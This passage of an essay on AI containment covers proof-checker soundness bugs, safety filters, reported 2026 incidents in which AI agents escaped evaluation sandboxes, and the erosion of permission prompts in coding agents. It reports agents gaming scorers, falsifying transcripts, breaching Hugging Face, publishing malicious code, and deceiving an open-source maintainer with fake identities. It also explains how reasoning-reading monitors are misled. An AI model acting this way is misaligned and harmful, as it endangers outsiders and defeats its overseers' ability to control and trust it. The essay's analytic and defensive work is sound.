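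Comparator cannot help if the challenge file states the wrong theorem. When OpenAI published ten machine-checked results around the start of August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the original problem. In the Navier–Stokes case, statement C allows an outside force, so the theorem does not cover a fluid without one. A reader who heard only that "the equations can blow up" might think it does.

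Axioms are easier to deal with. A dishonest prover can declare the desired theorem as a new axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Unfinished proofs cause a similar problem, because Lean lets users fill a gap with a placeholder, and the editor can still show check marks next to a theorem that relies on someone else's placeholder. But Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and anyone can run it in seconds. The list should contain at most three standard axioms.

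### Errors in the checker

The Collatz conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it too.

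Lean's kernel mishandled a certain kind of nested definition and skipped part of its type check. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), an attacker could use the flaw to prove any statement, even with Comparator in use. Nanoda did not share this flaw but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Adding independent checkers therefore protects much better against accidents than against attackers, because an honest mistake would hardly ever trigger two unrelated bugs, while someone who knows about both can trigger them on purpose.

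The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes another kernel bug from that summer. Patrick Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not affect Comparator. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying its check marks beside a nonsensical proof. Trail of Bits, a security firm, found that flaw in text-handling code outside the kernel while testing an AI method for reviewing code.

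*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* argues that this will get worse, because a model rewarded in training for getting past a checker will learn to exploit the checker's flaws, as models have done with other tests. A model that learned to fool both the kernel and the systems monitoring it could probably fool many people too. The incidents of 2026 make this more plausible because they show that such flaws exist and that AI helps to find them, but they are not evidence that a model in training has used one.

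People can also repeat a proof checker's decisions, which most gates don't allow. Lean's developers pushed a fix for the Collatz bug one hour after the report, by their own account in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. OpenAI built its Navier–Stokes formalisation with a version of Lean released after these repairs. After a fix, anyone can run old proofs through the corrected kernel and discard those that fail. A bank that repairs its payment gate can identify the past payments it should have refused, but it has already sent the money.

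### What people do with a proof

A theorem can be true, mean exactly what people think it means, and still help someone do harm. For example, a correct proof that a certain method breaks a widely used cipher would pass the kernel, and thieves could use the method. This is plausible, since *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic had used Claude to discover cryptographic weaknesses days before OpenAI announced its ten results.

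People also read explanations of proofs, which the kernel does not check. Moshkovitz asked an AI model to gather the main claims about one part of the Unique Games proof, which were scattered across many pages of the paper. That is a sensible way to start on an unreadable paper, but a prover that aimed to influence its readers would have the same opportunity in such an explanation as in the written plans that Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about.

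### From theorems to programs

A proof can establish what a program does, which makes proof checking more relevant to actions. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem about the Command Gate is a very short example. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, is working with the messaging service Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation on a much larger example, an attempt to verify the Signal protocol and its implementation.

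Verified programs can still fail in ways their proofs do not cover. *Who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. Testing found two bugs. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which the specification did not rule out. The other was a memory error in the C++ software that Lean programs run on, and the proofs relied on that software being correct. Neither bug was in the proved code, so the proofs were still valid, but they did not give users the security they wanted because an attacker can target whichever part is unverified.

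### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) extends this idea to AI systems that affect the physical world. A world model describes how the system's actions change its surroundings, and a safety specification states what must or must not happen. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model can leave out details, but it should include every future effect that matters to the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible.

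Suppose an AI system writes the program that fills a tank at the water plant. The tank holds 1,000 cubic metres, and the specification is that it must never overflow. According to the world model, the pump delivers at most 50 cubic metres a minute. The program reads the water level every two minutes and stops the pump if the level is 880 or more. The worst case is a reading just below 880, after which the pump runs for two more minutes:

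880 + 2 × 50 = 980

The tank cannot overflow in this model, and a verifier can confirm this however the AI system produced the program. But if contractors later install a pump that delivers 70 cubic metres a minute, the level can reach 880 + 2 × 70 = 1,020, and the tank can overflow. The proof is still valid, but its premise about the pump is now false, which no proof checker can detect. A cautious engineer could have assumed 70 from the start and stopped the pump at 850, for a maximum of 990, though the tank would then usually store less water.

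The world model plays the role that axioms play in mathematics. Most Lean proofs rely on the same three standard axioms, which mathematicians have studied for decades. But each engineering project needs its own assumptions about pumps, weather and people, and somebody has to establish them by measurement. A misaligned designer that knows where the world model is wrong can write a program that is provably safe in the model but harmful in reality.

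*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites recent work in which systems learned world models with a measurable error and used them to improve their behaviour with a safety guarantee. The paper proposes agents that keep refining their world models while software reasons about the consequences. This should help when an agent's model is wrong through ignorance, as when it notices that the tank is filling faster than expected. It gives less protection against a misaligned agent, because that agent would in effect be writing its own challenge file.

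The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that high predictive accuracy isn't enough to establish safety, because mistakes in observation, memory, planning or control can also lead to unsafe decisions. A model of the tank could predict the level correctly on every ordinary day and be wrong only when the pump runs at full power, which is the one case the guarantee exists for. So the approach looks most promising for narrow systems whose surroundings people built and can measure. A specification for the reorganised building firm would have to define a good outcome for its staff and customers, and its world model would have to predict what they do.

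### When the filter is much weaker than the model

The kernel is far less capable than the systems that write proofs for it. A theorem presented at ICLR 2026 gives a reason to doubt that an equally simple filter could screen a powerful model's other work. The theorem, from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), concerns a filter that examines each prompt before an untrusted language model receives it.

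In their main result, Ball and colleagues prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The result assumes that the filter's designers can test the model as much as they like but cannot look inside it. The filter must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, of which there are very many, since otherwise it could reject everything. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption that some computations take a minimum amount of time that no shortcut can reduce.

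A second result concerns filters that examine the model's answers. For some models and some kinds of harmful answer, no efficient filter can tell the harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model does. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment".

The theorems prove only that such models exist, which is narrower than that conclusion. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses in computer security often become real. In 2016, for example, thieves used one to take more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Such cases are a good reason not to trust a filter merely because it has passed its tests, but they do not show how often a filter will fail with the models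 people actually use.

Ball and colleagues also say that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. The Command Gate's guarantee still holds for a similar reason. Its rules forbid particular actions rather than trying to detect harm in general. The kernel avoids the difficulty by requiring the prover to supply a complete proof and rejecting any statement without one, so it doesn't have to work out what is wrong with a proposal, as a filter does. It therefore rejects many true statements, and mathematicians accept this because they can wait for a proof.

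Ball and colleagues apply their results to Bengio's Scientist AI. They argue that a guardrail would have to be about as intelligent as the agent it guards, so people could use the guardrail's intelligence and do without the untrusted agent. This objection is weaker against Bengio's longer-term plan for an agent built on the Predictor.

A designer could apply the kernel's rule to actions by refusing every action submitted without a proof of safety. This would work for the water tank, where the proof takes one line and the pump can stay off until somebody supplies it. But the owner of the building firm could never reorganise the crews, because nobody will ever supply such a proof. Ball and colleagues observe that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to judge how harmful it is. The owner could try two crews on a single site for a month, which would limit the damage from a bad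 plan but not screen it out beforehand.

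## The evaluation incidents of summer 2026

Neither the Command Gate nor a proof checker can contain an agent that has another route to the outside world, so both need a boundary around the proposer. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems or people during tests of the agents' hacking skills. At OpenAI, the agents broke through the boundary. In Anthropic's tests, there was no boundary because of a configuration error. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the boundary held, but the testers had deliberately given the agents access to the internet.

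All the tests measured how well a model could attack a computer. The testers gave an agent a practice target and asked it to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text, known as a flag. They switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, because blocked attempts would show little about the model's skill. That left the test's boundary as the main protection for everyone outside it.

### OpenAI: agents that broke out

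OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which agents try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI switched off the filters and left out two other safeguards: the instructions that tell its commercial models to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews their risky actions. It had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests.

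OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet, but the agents could fetch software from a shared service. In May, while the research model was still in training, agents began using this service to leave notes for one another, and by late May some had used it to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed both. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

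The activity went on for another week, until it crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service. It made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another unknown flaw, reached the internet again and rebuilt the message board. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

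Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool.

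The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the week of the attack for METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risk. They found that the agents had quickly worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But the agents expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

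About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, often after acknowledging in their reasoning that it was out of bounds. Some refused and left. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the post as authorisation, although the other agent had no authority to give any. One of CaMeL's agents made a similar mistake when it took another agent's message for its user's request.

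A boundary with no way out would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. OpenAI's first repairs closed particular flaws but kept the shared service, and the agents found another flaw in about a day. After the breach, OpenAI removed the service from the test environment, a more promising repair because it removes the whole route. But a sealed outer boundary alone would not have stopped the agents from taking over systems inside it. If staff had stopped the run on 27 June and investigated fully, they might have prevented the breach without a better boundary or a better model.

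A model willing to give up would have had much less reason to break out. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Training had partly encouraged the agents to persist. In some exercises, agents earned rewards after exploiting their surroundings when the intended tools failed, and OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one training run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how clearly OpenAI told the agents to stay within the test.

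OpenAI later found that the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 agents each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to break out, about 20 would try. A message board makes even a few such agents more dangerous, because each can share what it discovers with all the others.

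### Anthropic: agents that were told nothing was real

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic found a fourth in August and then scanned about 481 million transcripts without finding any others as serious. The same outside company had built all four tests. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

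In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it before the library removed it less than an hour later. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with the same name, and attacked it in four runs. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

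In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models' prompts had told them they were in a simulation, and the models then attacked systems that they described as simulated. In September, Anthropic (2026) revised that judgment after studying the first three incidents in more depth.

Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its run and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context. Those copies were much more likely to recognise the results as signs of a real system.

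Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had engaged in biased reasoning by interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also judged the models reckless because they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. The models were misaligned in the sense that they pursued the flag at the expense of things their developers cared about, but these findings are not evidence of a long-term plan against people.

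Opus 4.7's behaviour was closer to an honest mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Listing the permitted targets in the original prompt might therefore have prevented this incident.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. That is plausible, since the models in the first three used an open connection and basic attack techniques. But Mythos 5 might have tried to get around a closed connection. In simulated programming tasks that could not be completed within the sandbox, it tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs.

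Better alignment would have helped too, but it is hard to measure how much. The internal research model stopped its attack, as Anthropic would want, but it usually continued when researchers replayed the run. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models are clearly better on this test, but nobody should rely on their restraint when they still do something severely harmful in about a third of runs.

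Those percentages may overstate the danger, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. They may also understate it, because models that behave well when they are aware of being tested might behave worse in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested.

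Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5 also shows that a developer can give up some alignment for convenience. Anthropic trained one version on early alignment exercises, and another without them that was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake, and says their absence probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

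### AISI: agents with permission to use the internet

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which seven models attacked two simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. AISI let the agents use the internet so they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker. In 10 runs, it found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

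Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. These results suggest a large difference between models but don't measure it precisely, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents reused accounts and other material it had left behind.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer, who helps decide which changes the project accepts, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using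 sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Anthropic's finding of no concealment does not cover this case, although both involved the same model.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox into the institute's other systems, so a stronger sandbox would have made no difference. A narrower network policy would have helped, such as one that let the agents download approved tools but prevented them from creating accounts or sending messages. AISI already used more selective network controls in its other evaluations.

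Because AISI's policy allowed the agents to contact almost anyone, nothing checked their messages before they reached the maintainer. The maintainer therefore had to check them, without having agreed to do so. This is the same route to harm as the building firm's assistant misleading the owner about a supplier, except that here the agent tried to persuade a stranger. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

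A better-aligned model would probably have left the maintainer alone, as most of the models did. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because it was unclear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Errors in some prompts also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Those errors do not fully explain its behavior, since it acted the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI is still unsure whether or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

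### What the organisations changed

OpenAI's plan covers infrastructure, monitoring and alignment training. The company is moving untrusted code into more isolated virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls, so one compromised component should not open a path to the internet. It is also using its own models to keep testing these defences.

OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run behind the 27 June alert. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But staff had received an alert about two weeks before the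 breach, so the new response rule may matter more than earlier detection.

In alignment training, OpenAI is expanding its use of rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also teaching models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company paused training while it introduced new security measures. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

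Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has since added a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. It has also added more alignment training tasks in which the right response is to accept failure.

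Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody misconfigures the network, the instruction still makes sense, but the statement of fact becomes false and may lead the model to doubt that anything it finds is real.

AISI does not train the models it tests, so it will change how it tests them. It will require a specific justification for internet access, restrict that access more finely and monitor evaluations as they run. It also says that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its limits.

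Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. Anthropic tried an existing monitor, designed to review transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. This supports Fokou's decision to hide the agent's conversation from the second model in Parallax.

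The monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if the model had not written down that it had caused harm. A designer can run one monitor that receives the model's reasoning and another that does not, but both still depend on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, in tests of ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may describe different records, but the attempts are a good reason to keep a log that agents cannot alter.

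### Did separation fail, or had nobody built it properly?

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar treats both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents as failures of containment and argues that the principles security engineers have relied on for three decades still decide the outcome. The details largely support this view. OpenAI gave a shared service to agents that were supposed to be isolated, Anthropic and its partner did not check that the internet connection was closed, and AISI left the connection open on purpose. None of these arrangements met Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor.

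The tests also lacked much of what the proposals for separation recommend. Agents could run commands inside the sandboxes without approval for each one from a gate like Shield, so the agent that proposed an action also executed it. The incidents therefore provide strong evidence about boundaries but little about how well a carefully designed gate would work behind a sound boundary.

The newsletter writer thezvi does not see how OpenAI can meet the challenges ahead, even if it radically improves its ordinary engineering. The strongest evidence for this view is that the agents got out again after OpenAI had tested its sandbox and then repaired the shared service. A boundary is largely software, and models are getting better at finding flaws in software.

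Agents are also hard to isolate completely because useful work often requires outside resources. OpenAI's agents needed software packages, and AISI's needed tools from the internet. Engineers can supply some of these in advance, but a capable agent can look for weaknesses in every connection they leave open.

Anthropic's review gives some reason for optimism. In recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case in which a model broke through to outside systems it was not supposed to reach. Models had used some configuration errors, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. The evaluations Anthropic examined suggest that a boundary can hold against current models, but this does not guarantee that it will hold against more capable ones.

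The view that nobody had built the separation properly explains more of what happened. Closing the connection would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and a narrower policy would have prevented the worst of AISI's. Only the OpenAI case required agents to defeat a working barrier, and they did so through a service the company could remove. But anyone who claims that separation is sufficient has to account for the chance that people will build it badly. Three expert organisations did so, and OpenAI warns in its technical report that ordinary changes to a system can open new gaps after engineers have secured it.

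Combining a better boundary with a better-aligned model should reduce the risk further. Suppose a boundary fails in 1 per cent of evaluations and a model would exploit the opening 30 per cent of the time. About three evaluations in a thousand would then end in an attack. If better training reduced the 30 per cent to 3 per cent, the figure would fall to three in ten thousand. But this calculation assumes that boundary failures are independent of the model's behaviour. At OpenAI the two were closely connected, because the agents that kept trying to complete impossible tasks were also the ones searching the boundary for flaws.

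## Approval prompts in coding agents: how optimisation removes friction

People can also weaken a separation that engineers built correctly, because every check takes time. Anyone who waits for a check notices the delay, but far fewer people notice the harm it prevents, since a blocked command does no damage. People trying to work faster therefore tend to remove checks, and can gradually undo the separation within months of a product's launch. Coding agents are a good test of this claim because their developers have published detailed figures on how people use permission prompts and have since replaced many of those prompts.

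### What happens at a prompt

A coding agent is a language model that can edit a programmer's files and run commands on the programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that at launch, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely but had to ask permission before changing anything or running a command, apart from a few safe commands such as one that displays a file.

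Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of what a gate might need to catch. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). The agent listed the branches on a shared server and tried to delete every one that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. At a permission prompt, the program shows the command and waits for approval, so the user is the gate and has to notice from a line of code that the command would affect the shared server.

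The user can also tell the program not to ask again about commands of the same kind. Some of these rules are narrow, such as one that allows a code formatter. But a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python code it writes without asking, which leaves almost no check on what it does. Claude Code also has a bypass mode that skips the prompts altogether.

### A thousand approvals a day

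Suppose a software team's agents request 1,000 approvals a day and each takes ten seconds. The team then spends 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, a day on approvals. At £40 an hour, that costs about £111 a day, and everyone on the team can notice the delay.

After three days, the team has approved 3,000 requests and all of them were harmless. A manager might conclude that the prompts are useless. But if a fraction *p* of requests is harmful, and requests are independent, the chance of seeing 3,000 harmless ones in a row is

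(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This is still 5 per cent when *p* is 1 in 1,000, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the harmful rate is about 1 in 1,000. At this volume, that allows one harmful request a day.

The statistical rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of harmful requests at roughly 3/*n* after *n* harmless ones. A year of 250 working days gives 250,000 harmless requests and a bound of 3 in 250,000, so the team still could not rule out an average of three harmful requests a year. The real uncertainty is larger, because harmful requests are not spread evenly. If an agent has only edited web pages, its record is weak evidence of what it will do when somebody connects it to the customer database.

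A clean record doesn't show that the prompts are useful either. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *L* the average loss when one gets through, a prompt pays for itself when

*h* × *c* × *L* > cost of one approval

The approval costs this team about 11 pence. The manager knows that figure fairly well but can only guess at *h* and *L*, and has probably never measured *c*.

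### How the prompts wore away

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users began to tire of approval requests within weeks and approved about 93 per cent of them. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Many users stopped reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. The increase was steady across model releases, which suggests that it came from users becoming more willing to leave the agent alone, and not only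 from the agent becoming more capable.

By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was rising by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic found that 5 per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules for languages such as Python that allowed nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

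OpenAI noticed similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* a sizeable minority of users who let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run every command that began with "python". They argue that approval prompts harmed security by driving people to switch off the sandbox as well.

A product's design can speed up this removal of friction. In *Run mode not respected*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's support forum, a user complained that a box in an approval prompt was already ticked. Anyone who approved that one command without unticking the box also changed how the agent would handle later commands. Cursor acknowledged in its reply that the design wasn't clear enough about consent.

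### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

Developers have mostly replaced prompts in two ways. One is to run the agent in a sandbox and ask for approval only when it tries to leave the sandbox. Anthropic found that sandboxing removed 84 per cent of prompts in its internal use. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, report a smaller effect at Cursor, where sandboxed agents stopped 40 per cent less often. Zed, another code editor, now turns its sandbox on by default for everyone.

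The other replacement is a second model that reviews requests in the user's place. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how the two work together with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under the old system. The reviewing model approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, so there were three interruptions instead of 720.

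Anthropic's reviewer, which the company calls a classifier, receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. The agent therefore can't mislead it with a clever justification, and the same is true of the second model in Parallax. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. Parallax's gate had no such limit on refusals.

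These reviewers make mistakes. In an early Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a user's request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions.

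Whether this is an improvement depends on what the user did before. For someone in bypass mode, the classifier adds a check where there was none and sets aside overly broad rules like the one for Python. For someone who read every command carefully, Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards. The separation remains because the agent still can't approve its own requests, but a model now reviews them instead of a person. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on their reviewer to stop a model that hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox.

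Anthropic's advice has loosened quickly. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the classifier as a research preview, recommended using it in isolated environments. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic supports the change with test results, so this isn't simply carelessness, but it is still a large change in what counts as normal. Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, an idea it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

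### Why tools become agents

Gwern predicted this kind of change in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a response to Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. Such an AI calculates the best action and leaves people to carry it out. Gwern argues that people ask Google Maps for a route only because they want to get to their destination, preferably without driving.

The economic half of the argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one step takes a fixed amount of time, speeding up the other steps helps less and less. For example, suppose an agent spends ten minutes on a programming task and its user spends another ten approving commands. A new model that works ten times as fast reduces the total from 20 minutes to 11, and approvals now take up 91 per cent of that time. Removing them would have made the work twice as fast with the old model, but makes it 11 times as fast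 with the new one. So the incentive to remove a human check grows as the AI improves, even if the check takes no longer. Gwern saw the same pressure in high-speed trading and in drone warfare, where there were signs that operational demands were leading human overseers to approve decisions without properly reviewing them.

The other half of the argument is that being able to act can make a system more intelligent. A tool that predicts which chemicals will make good drugs learns from whatever data people give it, while an agent can choose the next experiment and concentrate on the chemicals it is least sure about. A coding agent similarly benefits from running a program, reading the error and trying again. CaMeL's agents completed fewer tasks partly because they lacked this freedom.

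Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that the best agent can never be worse than the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, and then it performs as well as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, and it compares only performance. A company that fears losing its database may prefer a slightly worse system that cannot delete it. Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change, but expects the pressure to continue.

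The market has largely moved as Gwern expected. The share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. It also found that business customers who adopted the classifier completed about 25 per cent more code changes, although keener users may have adopted it first. Companies can also remove friction through training, as Anthropic did when it penalised Mythos 5 for asking unnecessary questions.

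Gwern's argument is weaker as a prediction that gates will disappear. Most developers have looked for gates that take less time. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends the company's automatic reviewer to most users over a mode with no checks. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines and that only about 7 per cent of conversations are interrupted. With so few interruptions, users have little reason to turn it off.

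### Did the prompts do any good?

If people were approving commands without reading them, the prompts took time and prevented little, and removing them may have lost almost nothing. The 97 per cent approval rate doesn't show whether people were reading the commands, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99 per cent. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to commands. But people often reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, which is unrelated to safety.

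Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is much better evidence. The testers did coding work with the agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

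Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had nothing they cared about at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers working on their own projects, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. The exact percentage may therefore not apply elsewhere, but ordinary users would have to be several times as vigilant as these testers to match the classifier.

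The results also suggest that adding a tired person's review to the classifier would help very little. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. People and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, much like Drexler's critics with a shared blind spot.

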